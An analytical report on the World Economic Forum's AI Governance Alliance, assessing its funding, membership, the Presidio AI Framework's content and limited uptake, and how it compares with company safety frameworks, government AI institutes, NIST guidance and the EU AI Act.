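# The World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance: Influence and Track Record

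## What the Alliance is and how it works

The AI Governance Alliance is a group of companies, governments, academics and civil society organisations. The World Economic Forum set it up in June 2023 to write guidance on artificial intelligence, especially generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code on request. The Forum has since renamed it the AI Global Alliance. It has no legal powers. It holds meetings and publishes reports, so any influence it has must come through the people who attend the meetings or read the reports.

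### The Forum and its funding

The Forum is a not-for-profit foundation in Geneva that Klaus Schwab founded in 1971. It is best known for its annual meeting in Davos. During the rest of the year, more than 1,000 staff work through 11 centres, each with its own initiatives, according to the Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026). The Alliance belongs to the Centre for AI Excellence. Cathy Li heads the centre and oversees the Alliance, according to her profile on the Forum's site.

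Companies provide most of the Forum's revenue. In the year to 30 June 2025 the Forum took in 468.5 million Swiss francs, of which 286.7 million, or 61%, came from partnership and membership fees, according to its *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). Participation fees brought in 39.6 million. Another 61.1 million came from restricted funds, which are donations that the donor has tied to a purpose or period. The remaining 81.0 million is listed only as "other". The Forum had 925 partner companies at the end of that year and a record 973 partners a year later. Its income statement does not list initiatives separately, so it does not show what the Alliance costs or who pays for it.

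Orit Gadiesh of the consultancy Bain & Company and Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, were Forum trustees in 2025 and sit on the Alliance's steering committee. The chief executives of Salesforce and Accenture were also trustees. Salesforce has a seat on the steering committee, and Accenture helped produce one of the Alliance's first papers. The Forum depends on corporate partnerships, so it is unlikely to write rules that its partners would find burdensome, though these overlaps don't show that any company bought a conclusion.

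### From a summit in San Francisco to the launch

The Alliance grew out of a summit on generative AI that the Forum hosted with AI Commons, a non-profit, on 26–28 April 2023 at the Forum's centre in the Presidio in San Francisco. More than 100 people took part. The Forum's *Breaking Down Barriers* (2023) names the four co-chairs as AI Commons director Amir Banifatemi, the academic Pascale Fung, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela of LinkedIn.

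In June the Forum published the results as *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023). The listed contributors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell, staff from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, and Singapore's communications minister. None are from Anthropic or from OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had set off the boom that the summit was about.

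There are 30 recommendations: 16 on developing and releasing models, five on open innovation and international collaboration, and nine on social progress. Many are so broad that it is hard to imagine anyone objecting to them, such as those on shared terminology, AI literacy and the preservation of cultural heritage. A few are more demanding. Number 11 is that people should know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. Number 13 is for a step-by-step review of AI models before and after release, modelled on clinical trials and overseen by an independent auditor or an international agency, perhaps with a licensing system. Number 21 is that policy-makers should consider creating a global AI governance initiative. None of the 30 has a deadline, and none makes an existing body responsible for checking compliance.

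The Forum announced the Alliance on 15 June 2023. In *We must come together to ensure an AI future that works for all* (2023), it argued that a new body was needed because proposals from the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and others were promising but not enough without collaboration between governments and companies worldwide. In the launch release, the World Economic Forum (2023) named three areas of work: safe systems, sustainable applications, and resilient governance and regulation. In supporting quotes, executives from Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM welcomed the discussion and offered to contribute to it, but none committed their company to a specific change.

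In *AI Governance Alliance unveils inaugural report on equitable AI strategies*, Li later described the Alliance as "born from the Presidio Recommendations". That is fair for number 21, which suited the Forum as an organiser of meetings and which it carried out itself, although the recommendation was addressed to policy-makers. The Forum did not act on number 13, which would have constrained developers. The Alliance does not audit, certify or license anything, and the launch release contains no plan for it to do so.

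### How a report comes about

The Alliance mainly produces reports. A working group takes up a subject, and a company, which the Forum calls a knowledge partner, supplies staff and expertise. The working group comments on drafts, the steering committee advises and reviews, and the Forum publishes the report under its own name.

The Alliance published its first three papers in January 2024. According to Li, IBM Consulting worked on two of them: the Presidio AI Framework, about making generative AI models safe, and a guide for businesses that want to use generative AI. Accenture worked on the third, about government policy. Gary Cohn, IBM's vice-chairman, called his company "the knowledge partner for this paper series" in the World Economic Forum (2024) release. *Prof. Gasser is part of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance*, a Technical University of Munich notice about one of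 its professors, described the whole Alliance as "led together with IBM and Accenture".

The credits of the *Presidio AI Framework* (2024) give some support to that description. The Forum's own staff and seven "project fellows", all of whom worked for IBM, head the list. About 60 working group members follow, whom the Forum thanks for "critical input and feedback to the drafts". They came from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and Tencent, from universities, and from civil society groups such as the Future of Life Institute, Creative Commons and DataKind. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing here as well. It seems that IBM and the Forum wrote the paper and everybody else commented. This is a normal way to produce a white paper, but it differs from how the Forum's web page for the series, *AI Governance Alliance*, presented the papers, as the "collective insights" of more than 200 organisations.

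The Forum also states, in two disclaimers in the paper, that the findings do not necessarily represent its own views, those of its members and partners, or those of the individuals and organisations that took part. Google's listing as a contributor therefore means that someone at Google commented on a draft, not that the company agreed to anything in it.

Membership does not seem to bind anyone. In the launch release, the Forum promised "guidance, tools and resources". Its *AI Global Alliance* home page lists seven workstreams and invites organisations to become partners. The Forum mentions no duty to adopt recommendations, report on progress or allow inspections on that page or on the Alliance's history and partners pages. Private partnership agreements might contain such terms, but outsiders cannot check compliance with terms that have not been published.

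### The steering committee

The Forum's *Our Partners* page lists 15 people who "advise on and review the outputs of the Alliance". It does not mention a power to approve or block a report.

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies (10) | Kent Walker (Google and Alphabet), Thomas Kurian (Google Cloud), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Anna Makanju (OpenAI), Joel Kaplan (Meta), Gary Cohn (IBM), Sebastian Niles (Salesforce), Durga Malladi (Qualcomm), Orit Gadiesh (Bain & Company), Andrew Ng (DeepLearning.AI) |
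| Governments (3) | Paula Ingabire (Rwanda), Josephine Teo (Singapore), Omar Sultan Al Olama (United Arab Emirates) |
| Universities (2) | Sadie Creese (Oxford), Lan Xue (Tsinghua) |

Companies hold two thirds of the seats, and Google has two, as many as all universities together. OpenAI, which had nobody at the 2023 summit, now has a seat. Anthropic and civil society groups have none, although the same page opens by listing civil society organisations among the four kinds of member that the Alliance unites. Civil society groups can comment on drafts in a working group, but they are not on the body that reviews the result.

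The three ministers on the committee come from countries with an active interest in AI policy. But the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union, which between them have most of the leading developers or the strongest rules, have no official on it. They can still use the Alliance's reports, but the Alliance has no direct contact through the committee with the authorities whose decisions would matter most to the largest AI companies.

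Walker, Makanju and Kaplan run or help to run global affairs, the department that deals with governments and public policy, and Niles is his company's chief legal officer. Such senior people are well placed to carry a message to a minister, but probably less well placed to change how an engineering team tests a model before release. If the Alliance has changed technical practice at these companies, the steering committee is not the obvious way it would have done so.

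### How many members the Alliance has

The Forum's own membership figures for the Alliance are inconsistent. Its page for the January 2024 papers listed over 250 members from more than 200 organisations. A profile by the policy site Digital Watch, *World Economic Forum*, which seems to date from early 2025, gives over 600 members from more than 460 organisations. The Forum's current page *About the AI Global Alliance* lists "over 603 members from more than 500 organizations", while the current home page lists more than 1,200 individual members from more than 600 organisations.

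The figure of 603 is most likely old. It is close to the Digital Watch number, and although the list of events on the same page runs to June 2026, somebody could have updated the list without changing the count above it. An old figure would not explain why the home page implies two members per organisation, when the three smaller counts all imply between 1.2 and 1.3. The Forum does not explain whether organisations have begun to send more people or whether it has changed what it means by a member.

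Membership has grown since 2024 by any of these counts, which suggests that organisations see some benefit in joining. But even an accurate count would not show how many of them attend meetings, comment on drafts or read the finished reports. An organisation counts the same whether it sends one employee to one call or rewrites its safety procedures. Joining carries no published obligation, so companies have little reason to refuse. A membership of six hundred would mean much more if each organisation had agreed to an outside audit.

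### The earlier Global AI Action Alliance

The AI Governance Alliance followed earlier attempts by the Forum. In 2019 the Forum created a Global AI Council, whose members included Microsoft's Brad Smith. On 28 January 2021 it launched the Global AI Action Alliance, with over 100 companies, governments, international organisations, non-profits and academics. Its aim, according to the Forum's *Supplemental Information* (2021) for journalists, was to speed the adoption of "inclusive, trusted, and transparent AI". Members would identify promising tools, test them and spread good practice. IBM offered to share its approach to AI ethics, including the governance structure it used to assess its own projects.

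IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, co-chaired the steering committee of the Forum's older AI alliance with Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy that gave $500,000 to the project. VentureBeat reported in *World Economic Forum launches global alliance to speed adoption of trustworthy AI* that the committee also included the OECD, UNESCO and Sharan Burrow, who led the International Trade Union Confederation. The newer alliance's present committee has no trade unionist and no international organisation, so its leadership is narrower in that respect.

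It is unclear what became of the Global AI Action Alliance. Searches found no Forum page recording its closure, a merger or a final report. The Forum wrote in its 2023 launch release that the new Alliance "expands on the existing framework", which might refer to the older body, but did not name it. The new Alliance's published history begins in June 2023. The older body's staff and members may have moved to the new one. The Forum launched two alliances on responsible AI within two and a half years, both with IBM in a leading role, and does not seem to have published an account of what the first achieved before it started the second.

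### Three tests of influence

The Forum keeps a timeline of the present Alliance's work on its "about" page. It runs from June 2023 to June 2026, and every entry is a launch, a meeting or a publication. No entry records a change made by a company or a government. On the home page, under the heading of driving impact, the Forum gives "reports and frameworks" as examples of "tangible outcomes". The Alliance has done well by that standard, but any organisation that can fund publications could meet it.

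Citation is a more demanding test. It considers who refers to the Presidio AI Framework, the Alliance's main safety document, and what they use it for. A regulator basing a requirement on the framework is much stronger evidence of influence than a consultancy citing it in a footnote. Uptake is a harder test, which requires a company or government to have made a documented change in what it does and to have referred to the Alliance's work in doing so. Joining the Alliance or praising it does not count as uptake.

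The last test is how much the Alliance adds to what other bodies do. Several governments now have AI institutes that test advanced models or write guidance on them, and the leading developers publish their own safety frameworks, which set out what safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level of capability. If these efforts would have produced the same results without the Alliance, it contributed little, even if people cite it often.

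All three tests depend on written evidence, so they would miss a minister who changed her mind over dinner in Davos and never mentioned it. That is a real weakness when assessing an organisation whose business is conversation. But the Forum has every reason to publicise such cases when it knows of them, so their absence from its own timeline is some evidence against them.

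## The Presidio AI Framework and who cites it

The Presidio AI Framework, published in January 2024, is a short briefing paper on where in a generative AI model's life cycle to put safety measures and who should be responsible for them. It covers foundation models, the large models that others adapt to many tasks, and is the closest thing the Alliance has to a safety standard. In the introduction, the Forum complained that nobody had a view of these models' whole life cycle, that people didn't share an understanding of terms like "safety" and "red teaming", and that it was unclear which safeguards worked and who should apply them.

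### The life cycle and the people in it

The framework has six phases: data management, model building, release, adaptation, integration and use. Model building runs from design through training and testing to an internal audit. At release, the developer decides how much access to give outsiders. Another company may then adapt the model to a particular task, using methods that range from better prompts to further training, and integrate it into an application. The use phase covers people who type prompts into the developer's own interface. The Forum also promised to cover a model's "eventual retirement", but none of the six phases does.

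The framework has four main actors. If a bank turns a developer's model into an assistant for its customers, the developer is the "model creator", the bank is the "model adapter" and the customers are "application users". Someone who uses the developer's own chatbot is a "model user". The distinction between the two kinds of user matters because the bank's customers have no direct contact with the developer and depend on the bank to pass on what it knows about the model's weaknesses.

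The framework also has a scale of five release types, which the Forum took from a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face. As the developer gives more access, outsiders can examine the model more closely, but they can also misuse it more easily.

| Release type | Main safety benefit | Main safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | The creator controls all use, and responsibility is clear | Outsiders cannot examine the model |
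| Hosted (through the creator's interface) | The creator can block sensitive requests and track use | Outsiders still have little insight into the model |
| API (a connection for other software) | Users can adapt the model and help to find weaknesses, while the creator keeps control | Attackers can infer details of the model |
| Downloadable | Users can see and modify parts of the model | The creator struggles to monitor use, and users may bypass safeguards |
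| Fully open | Anyone can audit and improve the model | Misuse is more likely, and it is unclear who is accountable |

### Guardrails and shifting left

In the framework, a guardrail is any technical or procedural measure to reduce a risk. The Forum selected six, two for each of three phases, and was fairly candid about their limits.

| Guardrail | Phase | What it does | Limit that the Forum admits |
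|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Building | Testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave | It may miss unknown risks, especially before mass release |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Building | People rate the model's answers, and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer | It can introduce new biases |
| Transparent documentation | Release | The creator records how it made the model and what the model cannot do | Creators must balance disclosure against trade secrets |
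| Use restriction | Release | Licences, filters and tracking limit what people do with the model | Good tools and standard licences are needed |
| Drift monitoring | Adaptation | The adapter checks whether performance changes over time | None given |
| Watermarking | Adaptation | Hidden patterns identify AI-generated content | People can remove the mark or paraphrase the text |

"Shift-left" is a term from software engineering for testing a product earlier in its development. Here it means putting a guardrail at the earliest stage where it is useful. The framework has three such moves:

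- From release to building: the creator adds guardrails while making the model, and collects the facts that others will need about it.
- From adaptation or use to release: the creator adds further guardrails, sets rules for use and writes the documentation before others start work.
- From application to adaptation: the adapter adds guardrails for the particular use before putting the model into a product, and documents them for the product's users.

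The Forum gives the example of privacy law, which in some countries lets people ask a company to delete their personal data from a model. The creator may then have to retrain the model at great expense, and an adapter may struggle to stop the data from appearing in answers. Leaving the data out of training would have been cheaper, but none of the six highlighted guardrails covers selecting or cleaning training data.

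The Forum accepts that the placement of a guardrail can involve trade-offs between privacy, fairness, accuracy and transparency, and that cost matters too. It does not claim that earlier placement is always better, and it does not offer a method for weighing these factors.

### Red teaming, from the developer to the bank

Under the framework, red teamers should attack the model that the bank will use while its developer is fine-tuning and validating it. They try to insert hostile instructions into its input, get it to break its safety rules and make it leak confidential information. They also check whether it invents facts, reproduces copyrighted or personal material, or produces toxic content. The developer can still change the training at this point, so a failure is relatively easy to fix. The developer can also use another language model to generate the attacks, which saves a lot of time,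 though the Forum warns that this may introduce new vulnerabilities.

At release, the developer should tell the bank what it needs to know about the model's limits, which would sensibly include the attacks that still work. It should also restrict risky uses and give people a way to report incidents. If the developer releases the model through an API, it can respond to further weaknesses that outsiders find, but if people have downloaded the model, it has difficulty even tracking what they do with it.

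The bank then has to assess its own use case. It might test whether one customer can trick the assistant into revealing another's balance, a risk the developer had no particular reason to look for. The framework makes the bank responsible for building, validating and auditing the adapted model, but doesn't list the tests to run. Model users may keep looking for vulnerabilities after release.

This is sensible advice, and the Forum acknowledged that some organisations were already shifting left. But it leaves the bank's risk manager to answer most of the difficult questions, such as how many attacks the testers should try, whether the assistant can go live if one in a thousand succeeds, and who has the authority to stop it.

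The red-teaming list also has no test for help with cyberattacks or for the creation of biologically harmful compounds, even though the Forum mentions creating such compounds as a possible misuse elsewhere in the paper.

### Why nobody can comply with it

The framework contains no thresholds, no tests with pass marks and no means of verification. The Forum mentions internal validators and external auditors who test models "against defined metrics", but it does not define those metrics. The auditors might certify a model, but the paper does not specify what the model must conform to. A company could therefore announce that it follows the Presidio AI Framework, and nobody could show that it was wrong.

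Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, the Presidio framework has no criteria for issuing a certificate. The Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), a playbook that the Alliance wrote with Accenture, gives Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the audit firm Schellman as an example of evidence for a company's claims. Schellman has also published *WEF AI Governance Alliance Briefing Papers*, a guide to the Alliance's first three papers, and can explain the Presidio framework to its clients.

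The Forum called the document a briefing paper and described its contents as "by no means exhaustive". Publishing an outline in January 2024 was reasonable, provided the details followed.

### Who wrote it, and from what

IBM supplied all seven of the paper's project fellows, and the first endnote, on the risks of foundation models, cites a document by IBM's AI ethics board. The working group that commented on drafts had nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the leading developers of foundation models.

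At least one commenter seems to have had some influence. The Forum named five emerging safety techniques for the group to investigate. Two of them, liquid neural networks and BarrierNets, come from papers co-written by Daniela Rus of MIT, who was in the working group.

Much of the rest already existed too. Besides Solaiman's scale, the Forum cites a 2001 article on shift-left testing and a well-known paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences. IBM and the Forum mostly arranged existing ideas. That can help a manager new to the subject, but researchers have little reason to cite the framework when they can cite the originals.

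### The missing checklist

The Forum promised in the paper that the working group would produce a fuller list of guardrails and a checklist "to operationalize the framework" across the life cycle. These might have turned the framework from an outline into something a company could use.

Neither the checklist nor the catalogue of guardrails for foundation models seems to have appeared. The Forum's *Our Reports* page for the Alliance has 19 entries, from the 2023 recommendations to the reports of mid-2026, and none is either of these. The closest by description is a white paper on "AI value alignment", with frameworks for applying ethical principles throughout the life cycle, but a different Forum group produced it. The working group might have circulated a checklist privately, but outsiders could not have used it.

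A likely reason is that the group moved on to another subject. By December 2024 it was working with the consultancy Capgemini on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Capgemini's *AI safe systems and technologies* page describes the partnership entirely in terms of agents. The seven people best placed to write the checklist worked for IBM, and they may have left the project.

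### What the Alliance did with its own framework

The Alliance's later reports are the easiest place to look for the Presidio framework's influence, since one would expect the publisher of a useful framework to use it.

*Governance in the Age of Generative AI*, which the Forum's Alliance published with Accenture in October 2024, contains the best citation of the Presidio AI Framework. It advises governments to assess existing frameworks and encourage companies to adopt them. Its two examples are the Presidio framework and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Being listed alongside NIST's framework reflects well on Presidio, but the Forum was recommending its own work and did not name a government or company that had adopted the Presidio framework.

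In the same report, the Forum recommended that policy-makers agree on shared terms for models, applications and roles to clarify who is responsible for what in the AI supply chain. It suggested ISO 42001 as a guide, although the Presidio framework had offered a set of roles nine months earlier and this was the obvious place to use them.

The September 2025 playbook does not contain the word "Presidio". Three of its 96 endnotes cite the "Briefing Paper Series", the collective title of the three papers from January 2024. These endnotes support a definition of responsible AI, a point about the cost of fragmented regulation and a point about international cooperation, and none concerns guardrails.

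The Alliance's playbook does have a case study of a company adopting a framework, but the framework is NIST's. Workday, which makes software for personnel departments, mapped its existing controls to NIST's categories and built a questionnaire for assessing other companies' AI tools. A Workday vice-president had sat in the working group for the Presidio framework. Workday may use Presidio too, but the Forum would presumably have said so.

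The two reports on agents come from the Safe Systems and Technologies working group, which was supposed to continue the Presidio work. The Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), published in November, says in its introduction that it builds on principles from the OECD, NIST, ISO/IEC "and others". *AI Agents in Action* (2026), published in May, describes itself as the third part of a series that began with the December 2024 primer on agents. By this account, the group's work on agents began after Presidio.

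Some of the framework's thinking survived in the May 2026 report, whose foreword calls for governance "built in at the design stage", the same idea as shift-left. The report also introduces a written authorisation for each agent a company deploys. The authorisation records what the agent may do, what controls apply and who is accountable, and the agent must meet minimum requirements before it moves to the next phase. This is more demanding than anything in the Presidio framework, and it comes with a one-page summary that works much like a checklist. But it is for organisations that deploy agents, and each organisation approves its own authorisations. It would not help a developer decide whether a foundation model was ready for release.

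### Citations by others

Citations of the framework are hard to count because other things share the name Presidio. Microsoft has an unrelated open-source tool called Presidio that finds and removes personal data in text, and a search for "Presidio" and "guardrails" can easily return papers about it. The Presidio Recommendations of 2023 are also a separate document, so citations of them don't count as citations of the framework.

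The Forum has added to the confusion. Its list of reports uses "Presidio" only in the name of the recommendations, and its timeline of the Alliance's work lists only "Briefing Paper Series" for January 2024. Authors who follow this practice cite the series, as the Forum did in an endnote when it recommended the framework in October 2024. A search for the framework's title would miss that endnote, and a count of every citation of the series would include the three in the 2025 playbook that have nothing to do with the framework.

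Web searches can show who cites the framework but not how often. Counting the citations would require a citation index and someone to exclude results about other things named Presidio.

The clearest citations are from trade and policy websites. Besides Schellman's guide, these include *The Presidio AI Framework* (Baig and Khan, 2024), an explainer on the website of the data security company Securiti, where Baig is a product marketing manager and Khan is a legal manager for data privacy. Digital Watch's *The AI Governance Alliance of the World Economic Forum unveiled the Presidio AI Framework* is a news summary that repeats the claim that the framework covers a model's retirement. These pages helped publicize the framework, but they are weak evidence of influence, because audit firms and software vendors explain new frameworks to attract clients, whether or not anybody uses the frameworks.

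Searches found no law, regulation or government guidance that cites the framework. One international document that might be expected to cite it is the *GPAI SAFE project report* (2025) on the safety and assurance of generative AI, from the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. Its published summary mentions the G7's Hiroshima process and the commitments that governments and companies made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but not the Forum.

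The scholarly record looks similar. *Who is Responsible?* (2025), a survey of responsible generative AI, has a long table of governance frameworks. A search of it found entries from NIST, the OECD, the African Union, Singapore, Chile and Google, but none from the Forum. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) surveys the wider field. A search there found several developers' own safety frameworks and papers from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led forum that also brings together governments and companies. It did not find the Presidio framework.

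Searches of this kind can miss an entry in a long reference list, so there may well be academic citations that they did not find. A few more citations would not be much evidence of influence. A regulator, standards body or research group that had built something on the framework would be stronger evidence, but there is no sign of one.

### Could it have had influence without citations?

A defender of the Alliance could reply that briefing papers spread ideas, and that engineers do not cite sources in their procedures. Many of the people who commented on drafts of the framework had senior technical jobs, and some may have moved a test to an earlier stage as a result.

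This is possible, and some later documents do resemble the framework. *Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations* (2025), for example, sets out six stages in the life of a generative AI system, with governance checks at each. But the resemblance proves little, because the idea of managing risk over a product's life cycle is much older than the Alliance. If a company tests its models earlier now than it did in 2023, it could have got the idea from the Forum, from NIST or from ordinary software engineering practice.

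Better evidence would come from the framework's more distinctive parts, such as the four actors or the three named shifts. If a company's safety policy used either of these, and the version from before January 2024 did not, the Forum could reasonably claim to have influenced it. The drafting records of a technical standard could also show influence, as could a working group member's statement about what their employer changed as a result.

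NIST's website hosts an account of how Workday used NIST's AI framework. Searches found no equivalent for Presidio. The Forum could start collecting such accounts by asking the people on its working group list.

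## What members did, and how the Alliance compares with government institutes and company commitments

Google and Microsoft both sit on the Alliance's steering committee and publish regular reports on how they manage AI risks. If the Alliance had changed what they do, these reports would be a natural place to mention it, since companies like to credit respectable outside bodies.

### What Google and Microsoft report

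In Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), the company lists the Alliance among its partners and describes its aims in a single bullet point. It does not attribute any policy, test or product change to the Alliance. Google is much more specific about its debts to other bodies:

- It organises the whole report around the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and built its own list of AI risks on that framework.
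- Its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers dangerous capabilities in future models, follows an approach that the UK's government AI institute proposed.
- It obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification for the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace.
- Search, Ads and YouTube are adopting a standard for recording where an image came from, which an industry coalition called C2PA maintains.

Statements like these count as uptake. The entry for the Alliance only shows membership.

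Google's *Progress Report* (2026) does not mention the Forum or the Alliance. The newer report consists largely of case studies and no longer follows NIST's structure either, which limits what can be concluded from the omission. But it does mention the UK AI Security Institute, which received early access to Gemini 3 and has a memorandum of understanding with Google.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) has a long section on what the company contributes to outside bodies and learns from them. The section does not mention the Alliance, although Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice-chair, has called it "an important forum". It describes research agreements with government bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Singapore. It also describes work on best practices with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, and the Partnership on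 AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together. Lack of space does not explain the omission, since the section also covers Minecraft lessons and a council of teenagers.

A voluntary scheme can attract companies if it gives them a specific task. Under the G7's Hiroshima process, the OECD runs a reporting scheme in which developers describe their safety practices in a common format, and the Alliance has no equivalent form. Microsoft said it filed its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission to fulfil its voluntary commitments. According to Microsoft, more than 50 organisations have pledged to report under the second version.

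### Praise from other members

The search for uptake covered these reports by Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Meta or IBM, or national policies in Rwanda, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Uptake there is unknown, though some of these members have praised the Alliance.

On its partners page, the World Economic Forum quotes the Emirati AI minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama, who called the collaboration "instrumental" in spreading AI's benefits. He also mentioned a national roadmap for AI and the digital economy, but did not credit the Alliance with any part of it. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, said her country takes part so that it and its region don't have to "play catch up" on AI governance. That is a good reason to join, but she did not say what Rwanda has gained from joining.

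### Did the members influence the Alliance instead?

Gary Cohn of IBM wrote in his endorsement that the company looked forward to "contributing our own expertise". IBM did roughly that when its staff helped to write the Presidio AI Framework.

Google's history also suggests that some of the Alliance's recommended practices came from its members. In 2019, Google researchers introduced model cards, short standard summaries of what a model is for and where it fails. In 2023, Google's image search began using the company's SynthID watermark to identify AI-generated pictures. The Presidio framework recommended documentation and watermarking in January 2024, after Google staff had commented on drafts. Google cannot have taken either practice from the framework, but it may have influenced the framework's recommendations.

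Even then, the framework could help a company with no safety process by describing what the leaders do, and IBM deserves some credit for helping to write it, even if its consultants also gained some publicity. But the benefit would come from less experienced companies adopting the practices, and searches have not found one that did.

### The alternatives

Four other efforts try to influence the same developers.

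At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) summarises their promises to assess the risks of their models, define thresholds at which those risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and identify the safeguards. They were supposed to publish the resulting safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so at least four of the 16 companies had still not published one ten months after the deadline.

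The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, study and test advanced models. NIST's framework is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI, with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage risks. The EU AI Act is a law that sets extra duties for developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" (very large-scale) risks.

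| | Whom it binds | Access to models | What becomes public | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Alliance | Nobody | None | Reports and guidance | Nothing |
| Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks | Companies that volunteer | Each company decides | The company's own framework | Criticism, and possible fines in California |
| UK and US institutes | Companies that sign agreements | Yes, if the company agrees | Some joint research and reports | No penalty that Google or Microsoft mentions |
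| NIST's framework | Nobody | None | The framework itself | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | The Commission can evaluate models | Summaries of training data | Fines and limits on market access |

The rows for the Alliance and NIST are nearly identical, yet Google built its risk list on NIST's framework, and Microsoft uses the framework's four functions as headings in its report. So the Alliance's lack of legal power cannot be the only reason for its lack of visible uptake. NIST's framework has two advantages that the Presidio framework lacks. It comes from a government agency, and American companies may expect its ideas to appear later in contracts and rules. It also has categories that a company can match to its existing controls, as Workday did.

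### A company about to release a powerful model

In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments commissioned the report after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. A company that gets the same test result a week before a planned release may want to ignore it.

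Under the Presidio framework, the company should attack the model to find its weaknesses, document what it finds and restrict risky uses. The framework does not specify a test for biological weapons or a result that should stop the release. A company that does none of this faces no penalty, and the Forum has not published any rule under which the company would lose its membership.

If the company signed the Seoul commitments, it should have set a threshold for this risk long before. Once the model reaches the threshold, the company has to apply the safeguards it promised. Under the early company frameworks, it also has to hold the model back if the safeguards are not good enough. Ignoring the result would break a public promise, but outsiders might not be able to prove it. Pistillo gives the example of OpenAI's 2023 framework, in which one threshold depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully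 improved assistance" with such weapons, a phrase that reasonable people could interpret differently.

California has given these promises some legal force. Its law SB-53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also give companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

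Unlike the documents, a government institute could examine the model itself. If the company had an agreement like Google's, the UK institute's experts might test the model before release and form their own view of the danger. But access depends on the company's consent, so a company that wanted to hide the result could decline to share the model. Neither Google nor Microsoft describes an agreement that would let an institute block a release.

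With NIST's framework, the company would identify the risk, measure it, decide what to do about it and make somebody responsible. It would face no penalty for skipping these steps, but a large customer might ask how it applies the framework, and an outside assessor can check. Google Cloud, for example, publicized a "mature" rating from an assessment against NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

The EU AI Act is the only one of the five under which a public authority could override the company's decision. A developer that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU must assess and reduce that risk. It can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine the developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide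 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, which a board would take much more seriously than $1 million in California. The Commission has only had these powers for four months, so there is little record of how it uses them.

### The company frameworks are weak too

An evaluation by Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, suggests that company safety frameworks are less rigorous than this comparison might imply. They graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, the supporting quotes and their reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

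Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Best of all companies combined | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and who decides | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment of risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 39% | 17% |

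Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause in development. Several measured their risks relative to competitors' risks, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow.

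Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. A developer can rewrite its own framework at any time, so even these scores may be too high for the versions now in force.

The percentages depend on judgement, and they measure what a company has committed to on paper, which may differ from what it does. SaferAI's benchmark follows an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also one of the evaluators. A company might reasonably object to being scored against someone else's ideal, but that does not explain the gap between 18% and 54%, because every practice behind the higher figure came from one or another of the twelve companies.

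Even so, a company framework that scores 8% has an advantage over the Presidio framework. Because it states what that one company will do, outsiders can grade it, criticize it and notice when it changes.

The governance results also suggest that the Alliance missed an opportunity. Appointing a risk officer or setting up an internal audit requires no research breakthrough, and other industries have had both for decades. The Alliance can bring AI developers together with companies from those industries, so it seems well placed to press for both.

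### The case for the Alliance

The best argument for the Alliance is that it includes people the alternatives leave out. Li presented its first papers as a call for inclusive progress as well as safe systems. The company frameworks and the EU's rules on systemic risk apply to a small number of developers. Most governments lack an institute that OpenAI or Google would feel obliged to call before a release. A seat on a committee with senior people from both companies could be valuable for a country like Rwanda.

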